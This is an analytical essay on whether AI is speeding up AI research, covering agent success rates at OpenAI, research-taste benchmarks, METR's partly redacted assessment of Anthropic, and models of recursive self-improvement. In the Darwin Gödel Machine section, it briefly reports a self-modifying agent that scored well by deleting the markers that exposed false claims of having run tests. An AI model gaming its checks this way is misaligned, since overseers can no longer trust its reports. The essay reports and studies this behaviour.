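Apart from mathematics, AI research is probably the science that AI could automate soonest. Its experiments run on computers, and many finish within hours. It doesn't involve patients and needs little bench work. The companies that build the models can also use them to develop the next ones without convincing a customer first.

### The work inside an AI laboratory

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model would learn mathematics better if it saw easy problems before hard ones. She writes code to sort the training data, starts a small training run on a few dozen chips, and watches for crashes or sudden rises in the model's errors. She compares the result with an ordinary run and works out whether the difference could be due to chance. She then decides whether to repeat the test with a hundred times as much compute, try a variation, or drop the idea. Before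 she started, someone had to decide to give the chips to mathematics research rather than to another team that wanted them.

OpenAI sorts AI research into six phases, using a taxonomy from Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing experiments and systems, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing results, and communicating them. In January 2026 its researchers used coding agents mainly to write research and infrastructure code. By August they used them more for every kind of work, especially for technical help and for monitoring runs. Several teams that held office hours to help colleagues with broken experiments noticed fewer visitors, and one team ended its office hours.

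Companies automated engineering first because its results, like those in mathematics, can be checked quickly, which makes it well suited to reinforcement learning. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) observes that companies have used agents productively to make existing AI systems faster and cheaper, a task where progress is just as easy to verify.

Research taste is much harder to train. It may take weeks to learn whether a choice between two experiments was good, and usually nobody runs the rejected one. Taste also matters more as programming gets easier. If agents can write the code for a hundred experiments but the company has enough chips to run only ten, progress depends on which ten it chooses.

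### How often OpenAI's agents succeed

In November, OpenAI reported that its agents were completing a larger share of research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

These tasks are whatever researchers asked for, so they have no answer key. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the outcomes. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need and counted only those whose outcome it could determine. It also left out of its chart any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. OpenAI updated the method for its November report, so the two reports' figures may not be directly comparable.

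Excluding uncertain outcomes could bias the result, because failures go uncounted if researchers often abandon hopeless sessions without recording why. The classifier may also mistake a plausible result for a correct one. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* mentions that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

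Success rates vary greatly with the kind of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI's summary, TechRadar and the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Some rows are broad categories and others are specific tasks, so the rows may overlap.

| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
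| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

The rate is lowest for a kind of programming, although programming was the first work that AI took over. This is probably because researchers now give agents large, difficult programming tasks. Code that serves a model to millions of users has to fit a complicated internal system, whereas an agent monitoring a run mainly has to notice when something goes wrong.

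OpenAI warned that some of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). For example, if requests were split evenly between monitoring and inference code, the rates in the table would average 52%. If monitoring grew to three quarters of requests, the average would rise to about 66% without any improvement in the agents. Grouping tasks by length doesn't solve this, because an easy task and a hard one can both take three hours.

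The measured success rate could also understate the agents' improvement, because researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder work. In OpenAI's September data, researchers delegated longer and higher-level tasks over time. To measure how much the agents themselves have improved, the company would have to give old and new models the same sample of real requests.

### Why researchers use agents that often fail

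An agent that fails more than half the time can still save a researcher time. If failed work is worthless and p is the chance of success, delegating saves time on average when

time to brief the agent and check its work < p × time to do the task by hand

If an agent succeeds 46% of the time on a task that would take a person three hours, delegating the task saves time on average only if briefing the agent and checking its work take less than about 83 minutes. At March's success rate of 23%, the limit was 41 minutes. Agents are therefore most useful where a person can spot a failure quickly, which again favours engineering over open-ended research.

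Use of agents has grown much faster than their success. The median OpenAI researcher's daily agent use was worth just over $600 at list prices in mid-August, $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. At the 90th percentile, it was worth $23,000 in October. Infobae reports that agents now do the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher every calendar day, eleven times as much as in May. These figures measure effort, including work that leads nowhere.

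OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. The answers are hypothetical, but giving up a larger share of headcount than of compute fits the idea that compute is becoming the scarcer resource as agents take over more of the labour.

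### What Google and Anthropic measure

Naam reports in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that Google DeepMind published a similar chart with Gemini 4 Argon. The chart covers only one period, so it can't show whether the agents are improving. Naam reads the chart as showing that they succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes. His figure for OpenAI is 16 minutes, but Google's model isn't necessarily weaker, because the two companies' researchers may delegate different work.

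In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude still did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings.

Outsiders can't tell from the share of work that Claude leads how much of that work was good or how much of it mattered. The total may also include work that nobody would have paid a person to do, such as hundreds of extra tests, so Claude's share could rise even if people kept doing everything they did before. By contrast, OpenAI's figures measure how well agents do what researchers ask of them, but exclude the decisions that researchers never delegate.

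### Who has the ideas

OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. The people responsible for pretraining credited humans with every central idea in GPT-6 Astra, which models then helped carry out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, they said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said that Codex had contributed key insights. Another came up with the main idea himself, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. For both models, researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named.

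These recollections come from a few people, and credit for an idea that emerged from a conversation is hard to divide. Still, they suggest that within a few months AI went from making no noticeable contribution to research ideas in one part of the company to making some. OpenAI's staff generally believe that they still choose promising directions better than the agents do. According to the Russian article, one pretraining researcher agreed but was "not at all sure" that this would last.

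### TasteVal

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) of P-Zero Research tried to measure taste separately from programming skill. The model being tested designs experiments and interprets the results but can't run code. A separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs the experiments for both the models and the human participants.

In each of the eight tasks, participants try to get the best possible score on a problem from AI development, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. They get 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip and 120 hours in total. At least two of 24 human experts attempted each task. The experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. They couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

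The main result is a compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = compute the expert needed / compute the model needed

The multiplier is the computing an expert uses to reach a given score divided by the computing a model uses to reach the same score. If the expert takes 40 hours of computing and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2. The best of 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, reached 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human run. The comparison somewhat favors the human experts, because Jaffe and Sherburn averaged a model's six runs on each task but used only the best human attempt.

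Since December 2025, the multiplier of the best models has doubled every 3.0 months, compared with every 14 months before. But their final scores, relative to the expert's, have doubled only every 14.6 months, without accelerating. Diminishing returns probably explain the difference. An expert may spend the last 20 hours on a tiny improvement, so a model that ends only slightly higher can pass the expert's final score much earlier. The fast trend therefore mainly measures how quickly models reach results that people can also reach, and is weaker evidence about results that people can't.

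Jaffe and Sherburn had another AI model label 540 of the final submissions by how original they were. None contained a component absent from the published literature, and most of the better ones combined known methods. Of the human submissions, 20% followed an existing recipe, 72% combined known parts, 8% changed a part, and none introduced a new one. The test therefore provides no evidence that people are more inventive than models. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something.

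The records show that the strongest experts were more scientifically cautious than Claude Fable 5.1. They began by measuring how much their results varied by chance, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point, so it risked building on lucky results.

Real research rarely has a clear scoring rule, so Jaffe and Sherburn withheld it from the models in versions of four tasks. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and no experts attempted these versions. But both multipliers fell by roughly the same proportion, which suggests that missing information lowers the multiplier without slowing its growth. At a doubling time of three months, such a drop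 would delay progress by only three or four months.

### Choosing the problem

TasteVal assigns the problem, so it doesn't test whether a model would have picked a good one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a separate benchmark, comes closer. It asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for other human researchers.

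With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so Fable 5 may have done hardly better than guessing. Its choices were not necessarily bad, though, because nobody carried out the proposals and the benchmark uses human preferences as the correct answers. A model would lose points wherever it picked a better proposal than the researchers did. TasteVal doesn't have this weakness because its experiments were run.

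### Two questions for a conference

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a research question and let them decide how to answer it. The questions came from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from what a model for tables of data can handle.

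For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and access to chips and the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work on the scale that conference reviewers use, from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). Its paper on personas got a 2 and the other got a 1.

The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashing machines with only a few logistical interventions from people. Nine of the eleven collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected errors that the agents couldn't resolve. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled those of the human authors.

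The trouble began when the agents tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, got weak results and dropped them. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. An AI reviewer that could see only the finished paper never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats when they should have reconsidered their approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

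The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that they are known in the debate about self-improvement for arguing that AI will transform the economy only over decades. But the scores were so low that bias is unlikely to have changed the verdict, and a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures. The small sample is a more serious limitation.

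Opus 4.8 also had a multiplier of 0.84 on TasteVal, statistically indistinguishable from the expert baseline. It can therefore design experiments about as well as a specialist when the problem and the score are fixed, but can fail badly when it has to decide what would count as an answer. This is a good reason not to treat TasteVal as a measure of general research ability. Opus 5.5's multiplier is 2.7 times as high, so if it also failed such open questions, the case for a separate bottleneck would be much stronger.

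### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

Naam believes that AI also performs far worse on everyday tasks inside the companies than its benchmark results suggest. By the rule of about five ECI points per doubling, current models should succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about six hours at Google and nine hours at OpenAI. In the companies' own data, the figures are nine and 16 minutes, so the benchmark-based estimates are 41 and 33 times too long.

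Part of this gap may come from differences in whose working time is measured, since people who know a project may be up to ten times faster than the people METR measures. If the companies' figures refer to such experts, a gap of 33 to 41 times shrinks to about three to four times. Naam accepts that experts are faster, but points out that a factor of ten doesn't close the gap. The factor also may not apply in full, because OpenAI's task lengths are estimates of how long "a human" would need, and these may be based on an ordinary engineer.

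Real requests are also often ambiguous, and some are impossible. A researcher may ask why a training run went wrong when the records don't contain the answer. Suppose 15% of requests fail for reasons unrelated to their length. An agent would then have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a curve as flat as the one METR fitted to Claude Opus 4.5, this would make the 80% horizon about ten times shorter, while the 50% horizon would fall by less than half. A modest number of bad requests can therefore explain a large part of the gap. Naam already allows for them in his figure for OpenAI, so this objection applies more to his figure for Google.

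As with messy work in general, a gap that stays the same size only delays the trend. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take a year and a half at METR's latest rate, or about three years if each doubling takes seven months. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than benchmark-based forecasts predicted.

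OpenAI's four headline percentages allow a rough check. If the success rate falls with task length along the same kind of curve that METR uses, the percentages imply a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months, which is somewhat slower than METR's trend. The implied 80% horizon grows only from about 13 to 16 minutes, which seems to support Naam. But this second result is very fragile because it extrapolates from tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes. The 80% horizon would not have grown at all if March's rate for the longer tasks had been 12% instead of 13%, and it would have nearly doubled if the rate had been 14%.

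The change in what researchers delegate makes any such trend less certain. If they gave their agents harder work each month, the measured horizon would have grown more slowly than the agents' ability. Four months of data from one company are too little to distinguish this effect from an actual slowdown. Naam has shown that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents can reliably do with real requests, but not that the difference will keep growing.

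An 80% success rate may also be a stricter standard than a laboratory needs, since researchers can check the work and discard failures. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, found capabilities there advancing roughly twice as fast as before October 2025 and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

Naam's correction is still substantial for a milestone that requires agents to work without supervision. If the 50% horizon on OpenAI's real tasks starts at 2.2 hours in October 2026 and doubles every five months, it would reach a working month in spring 2029, two years later than METR's tasks suggest. The 80% horizon starts at 16 minutes and would reach a working month in mid-2029 if it doubled every 3.6 months, or in summer 2030 if it doubled every five. If it grows as slowly as Naam believes, it would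 take until well after 2030.

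## Whether AI is already speeding up AI development

Agents can speed up an AI company before they can work unsupervised for a month. If they take over enough of the programming and monitoring, researchers run more experiments and finish the next model sooner, even while people still make every important decision. The main evidence that this is already happening is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026.

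Labour uplift is easily confused with AI-attributable acceleration. Labour uplift is how many times more productive AI makes the people who use it. AI-attributable acceleration is how many times faster AI models improve because AI helps to build them. A large labour uplift can produce only a small acceleration.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

Suppose AI makes 60% of a research team's work 12 times faster and leaves the other 40% unchanged. Work that used to take 100 hours now takes 40 + 60/12 = 45 hours:

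labour uplift = 1 / (0.4 + 0.6/12) ≈ 2.2

Even infinitely fast AI would raise this only to 2.5, because the other 40 hours don't shrink.

Progress would speed up by less than 2.2 times, because researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Companies also improve models by training them with more compute, which faster researchers don't speed up.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much uplift a doubling of progress would require. She treats capability as the product of training compute and algorithmic improvements that get more out of each chip. In her simple model, labour and compute for experiments are about equally important in finding such improvements:

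rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With a fixed number of chips, labour must therefore quadruple to double the rate of algorithmic progress. The table applies this rule. Its last two columns assume that algorithms account for half or two thirds of overall progress. This matches Cotra's estimate that algorithms would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress.

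| Labour uplift | Algorithmic progress | Overall, if algorithms are half | Overall, if algorithms are two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 times | 1.5 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times | 2.3 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times | 2.6 times |

The team in the example would speed up overall progress by only 20 to 30%. Cotra estimates that Anthropic needed a labour uplift of about 4 to 9 times to double its pace, allowing for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration comes from AI. She thinks it may now need about 10 times, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. The human workforce grows no faster than before, so AI has to contribute more and more to maintain the new pace.

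The square root is a convenient assumption. If labour mattered less than experiments, and progress rose with the cube root of labour, doubling overall progress would take an uplift of 16 to 27 times, even before the easy discoveries ran out.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and saw data on unreleased models, algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount, code and spending on agents. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly for data analysis.

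The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Unreleased models contribute to that result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three from 2026, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August to September, and Model 4 in September to October. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 (the document on abilities and risks that Anthropic publishes with a model) had reported a 1.7-times acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

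The choice of models and trend lines makes a considerable difference:

| Analysis of index scores | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (1.5–2.8) |
| METR's alternative analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 times |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |

METR's overall conclusion also draws on the interviews and internal data. Most of the staff on the project think Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Zvi notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration.

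METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress now runs at twice the old rate, it would run at 1.2 times the old rate without AI, so AI makes it about 1.7 times as fast. With METR's low and high figures for total acceleration, AI would make progress about 1.2 or 2.1 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, though compute kept growing and improving the models. METR thinks other causes unrelated to AI probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

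People still do the decisive work in AI development. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, though there are signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's summary of METR's view, which is that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

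METR also looked for anything that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data. However, its understanding changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, and METR says it isn't confident in its present view.

### What outsiders can't check

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions cover METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, its analysis of bottlenecks and the detailed list of data it saw. Outsiders can examine the AECI chart and try other trend lines, but they cannot verify the 80% figure.

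METR concedes that the public must rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. It also says that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. Publishing everything would let other researchers test METR's interpretation, though it might not end the argument because so much of the evidence is ambiguous.

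McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them by saying that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and that disclosing them would show other companies how to go faster. This is plausible, since a method that doubles the pace of progress would be extremely valuable to a competitor. Zvi suggests that the US Congress should ask for the full report and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. Lawmakers could then see the evidence without revealing it to competitors.

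Anthropic's interests are mixed. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress may attract investors. But METR's conclusion also made Anthropic's earlier safety report look too reassuring. Anthropic could redact evidence, but it could not stop METR from sharing its main conclusions about risk or disclosing how much they depended on the redacted information.

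### Was AI the cause?

The LessWrong user nostalgebraist argues in a November 2026 comment in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) that Anthropic may simply have caught up with OpenAI. The best score on Epoch's ordinary index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and OpenAI's models account for that change. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their growth also roughly doubled, so each company sped up once, about a year apart. Coding agents in 2024 were too weak to have caused OpenAI's acceleration. The same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, could explain Anthropic's.

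This fits METR's view that other causes were important at the start. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR argues that more hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. OpenAI's history weakens that argument. On nostalgebraist's reading, OpenAI's models kept improving at a roughly constant, faster rate after 2024, although nobody credited coding agents with the original change. METR may have a good reason to treat Anthropic differently, but its reasons for crediting AI are redacted.

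Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been faster than its scores showed, which would make the old trend line too flat and the later acceleration look too large. The lower figure of 1.4 times for all developers is compatible with this. METR also considers a more favourable explanation, that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Other companies' scores would then be a poor standard for judging Anthropic's progress, and 1.4 would be too low. The public evidence isn't enough to choose between these explanations.

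Anthropic could also have started training its models more narrowly for the kinds of tasks in benchmarks. AECI covers tasks that a computer or another model can grade, and Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's warning that messier work may not have sped up as much. The rapid rise on the Remote Labor Index suggests that recent gains extend to some paid work, but that test began only in October 2025, so it has no earlier trend for comparison. Naam finds that agents do far worse on real requests than benchmarks predict, but had to rely on data from OpenAI and Google because Anthropic hasn't released comparable detail.

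A single large improvement can look like a faster trend. On METR's chart, the new line rises by about 29 points a year, according to the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) in *dprkay's Shortform*, so the old one rose by about 15. A one-off jump of 15 points would double one year's progress without speeding up the next. The switch to the larger Mythos models may have produced such a jump. dprkay redrew the chart with Claude's help and found that a jump alone doesn't fit the data, but a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate fits quite well. That would still be a large acceleration, though smaller than METR's main estimate.

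Higher spending is harder for outsiders to rule out. METR's confident statement covers training compute, but Anthropic could also have spent more on experiments, data and staff. In Cotra's formula, quadrupling either experiment compute or labour doubles algorithmic progress. Spending was already growing before October 2025, so it could explain the steeper line only if it then grew faster. METR had data on staff numbers and on compute in many areas, and still credited AI with most of the current acceleration. Readers would need those figures to check that judgement.

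Data from other companies give weaker support for a doubling caused by AI. OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily, but the company's internal capabilities index has grown only 17% faster than Epoch's estimate for the industry. Google DeepMind found no statistically significant acceleration on its own index. These indexes use different tests and cover different periods, so they can be compared only roughly with Anthropic's. The time horizons that Kinniment and colleagues published in November also show no clear acceleration beyond the pace of 2024 and 2025, but they cover only public models.

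There is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic's scores are rising faster, but much weaker public evidence that AI is the main cause. If AI is the cause, growth should speed up again as Anthropic's agents improve, and companies that use agents just as heavily should see a similar change. If Anthropic was instead catching up, its growth should stay near the new rate or slow down.

### Why "12 times faster" is weak evidence

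In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them and individual gains don't speed up a whole company by the same factor.

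The question is also hard to answer correctly. Suppose a researcher uses an agent to build, in one hour, a chart that would have taken her twelve hours by hand. The agent made this task 12 times faster, but the chart added little to her research, because without the agent she would have looked at the raw numbers for ten minutes and moved on. She will overestimate her productivity gain if she bases it on the tasks she now does, since many of them were never worth doing by hand.

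In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents said that AI made them a median of 3 times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. They estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027. The direction is believable, but METR sees tentative reasons to doubt the size of these estimates too.

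METR found earlier that developers can be wrong even about whether AI helps them. In its trial from February to June 2025, experienced open-source programmers took about 20% longer with AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools are much better now, so the measured slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgment is still a good reason not to rely on a quick poll.

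A follow-up trial began in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, consider its data unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and recruitment gets harder as the tools become more useful. Those who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured benefit too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part. Some developers ran several agents at once, so METR couldn't reliably measure how long each task took.

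Measuring output avoids some problems of self-reports but has others. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates that, if each line is as useful as before, coding agents must have made researchers more than twice as productive. For example, if research output rises with the cube root of the amount of code, 8 times the code gives twice the output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions, and agents may write longer code or code that nobody needs.

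Anthropic staff had previously reported a fourfold gain from Claude Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, for this claim to hold across the whole job, the AI would have to be as valuable to Anthropic as having technical employees who, without AI, did everything four times as fast, including thinking, writing and meetings. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached that level.

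Cotra notes that the 12-fold figure from the poll is close to the tenfold uplift she derives from METR's doubling. The agreement deserves little weight because her estimate is very uncertain and the poll may measure something else. If staff were thinking of the 60% of their work that AI speeds up most, an accurate answer of 12 would mean only a 2.2-fold uplift across their whole job.

### Anthropic's threshold for acceleration

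The size of the acceleration has practical consequences for Anthropic. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links safeguards to capabilities, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra summarises the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic meets the threshold if:

- it observes or expects overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research;
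- AI's automation of that research plausibly explains the increase, rather than more compute or other inputs.

By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development, according to Rodriguez.

In its February risk report, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, because the staff survey was too small and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

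In its public August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR could read. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

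METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. But it says that those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold, and that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

Anthropic's later statements were closer to that view. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Zvi. It wrote in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who did not see the unredacted report, concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has probably crossed it.

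Whether she is right depends partly on the baseline. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much, while METR's is the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. If progress in that period was unusually slow, which METR considers possible, twice that rate may still be below the threshold. However, the policy counts expected as well as observed progress, and AI only has to be a plausible cause. Given a central estimate of about 2, it would be reasonable for Anthropic to apply the safeguards now rather than wait for a more precise figure. McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stands relative to the threshold.

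Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, one way for a model to reach the most serious level of self-improvement was to cut the time for a generational improvement to a fifth of what it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. The highest acceleration that METR considers unsurprising at Anthropic, a factor of 3, would be well below that fivefold speedup.

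## When self-improvement would sustain itself

AI self-improvement would sustain itself if progress kept getting faster even when a company hired nobody and bought no more chips, because every improvement in AI would bring the next one forward. A company could also double its pace of progress with AI's help and then stay at the new pace, which would not meet this definition. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, prefer the definition to the vaguer term RSI. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably lead to an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues point out that it might not, because improvements may get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them.

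### Systems that improve part of themselves

Naam distinguishes five types of self-improvement, ranging from AI that makes human researchers more productive, through increasingly autonomous systems that still face diminishing returns, to a runaway loop. He sees real progress only on the two mildest types, in which AI helps researchers and powerful models train and improve smaller ones. The Hyperdimensional post *Iron Makes Iron*, written by an OpenAI employee in November 2026, uses the term "weak recursion" for a technology that is a key input into its own production. Two systems from May 2025 each improved part of themselves without starting a runaway loop.

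The Darwin Gödel Machine, from Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia, rewrites its own harness. It starts with a simple coding agent and repeats three steps:

1. The system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those that scored well.
2. That agent reads records of its own failures and edits its own code.
3. The new version attempts a set of software repairs. If it still works, it joins the archive.

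Over 80 rounds, the system's score on SWE-Bench rose from 20% to 50%. Useful edits to the harness included finer tools for viewing and changing files, and a step that compares several solutions before choosing one. But the underlying model's weights never changed, so a better harness could only get more out of the same model. When the researchers asked the system to stop agents from falsely claiming to have run tests, one version scored well by deleting the markers that exposed such claims.

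Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to improve algorithms. The models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores every version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve made a matrix operation used to train Gemini 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. So the operation must have taken up only about 5% of training time, and even an instantaneous version would have saved no more than that. AlphaEvolve thus sped up the training of the models it uses, but a training run that is 1% shorter doesn't make the next Gemini noticeably better at finding algorithms.

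Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to cause "growth spurts" of this kind. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Progress also stalls if one part of training becomes very efficient while the rest doesn't improve. In July 2026, METR tested agents on NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train faster. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors' labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and their returns fell much more slowly.

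Even self-sustaining improvement might be limited to certain kinds of work. Much of the work on training algorithms is easy to score, so AI's progress there, and perhaps in mathematics and programming, could keep accelerating while it improved at an ordinary pace on tasks that are harder to score.

### The threshold

A simple growth equation shows when a loop would sustain itself. Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how much research a given set of chips can do, and let R be research effort:

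dS/dt = k × R^a × S^(1−b)

The constant k only sets the units. The exponent a gives the returns to effort. If a is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace, and if a is lower, some of the extra effort duplicates work. The exponent b shows how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate:

growth rate = k × R^a × S^(−b)

With constant effort, this falls as software improves. If b is 1, for example, each doubling of S halves the growth rate.

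Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as good lets those chips do twice as much research, so R is proportional to S. In suitable units, R can be replaced by S:

growth rate = k × S^(a−b)

Progress accelerates if a is larger than b, that is, if r = a/b exceeds 1. Each doubling of S then takes 2^(b−a) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that a is 1 and the first doubling takes six months.

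| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 0.61 times as long | 15 months |
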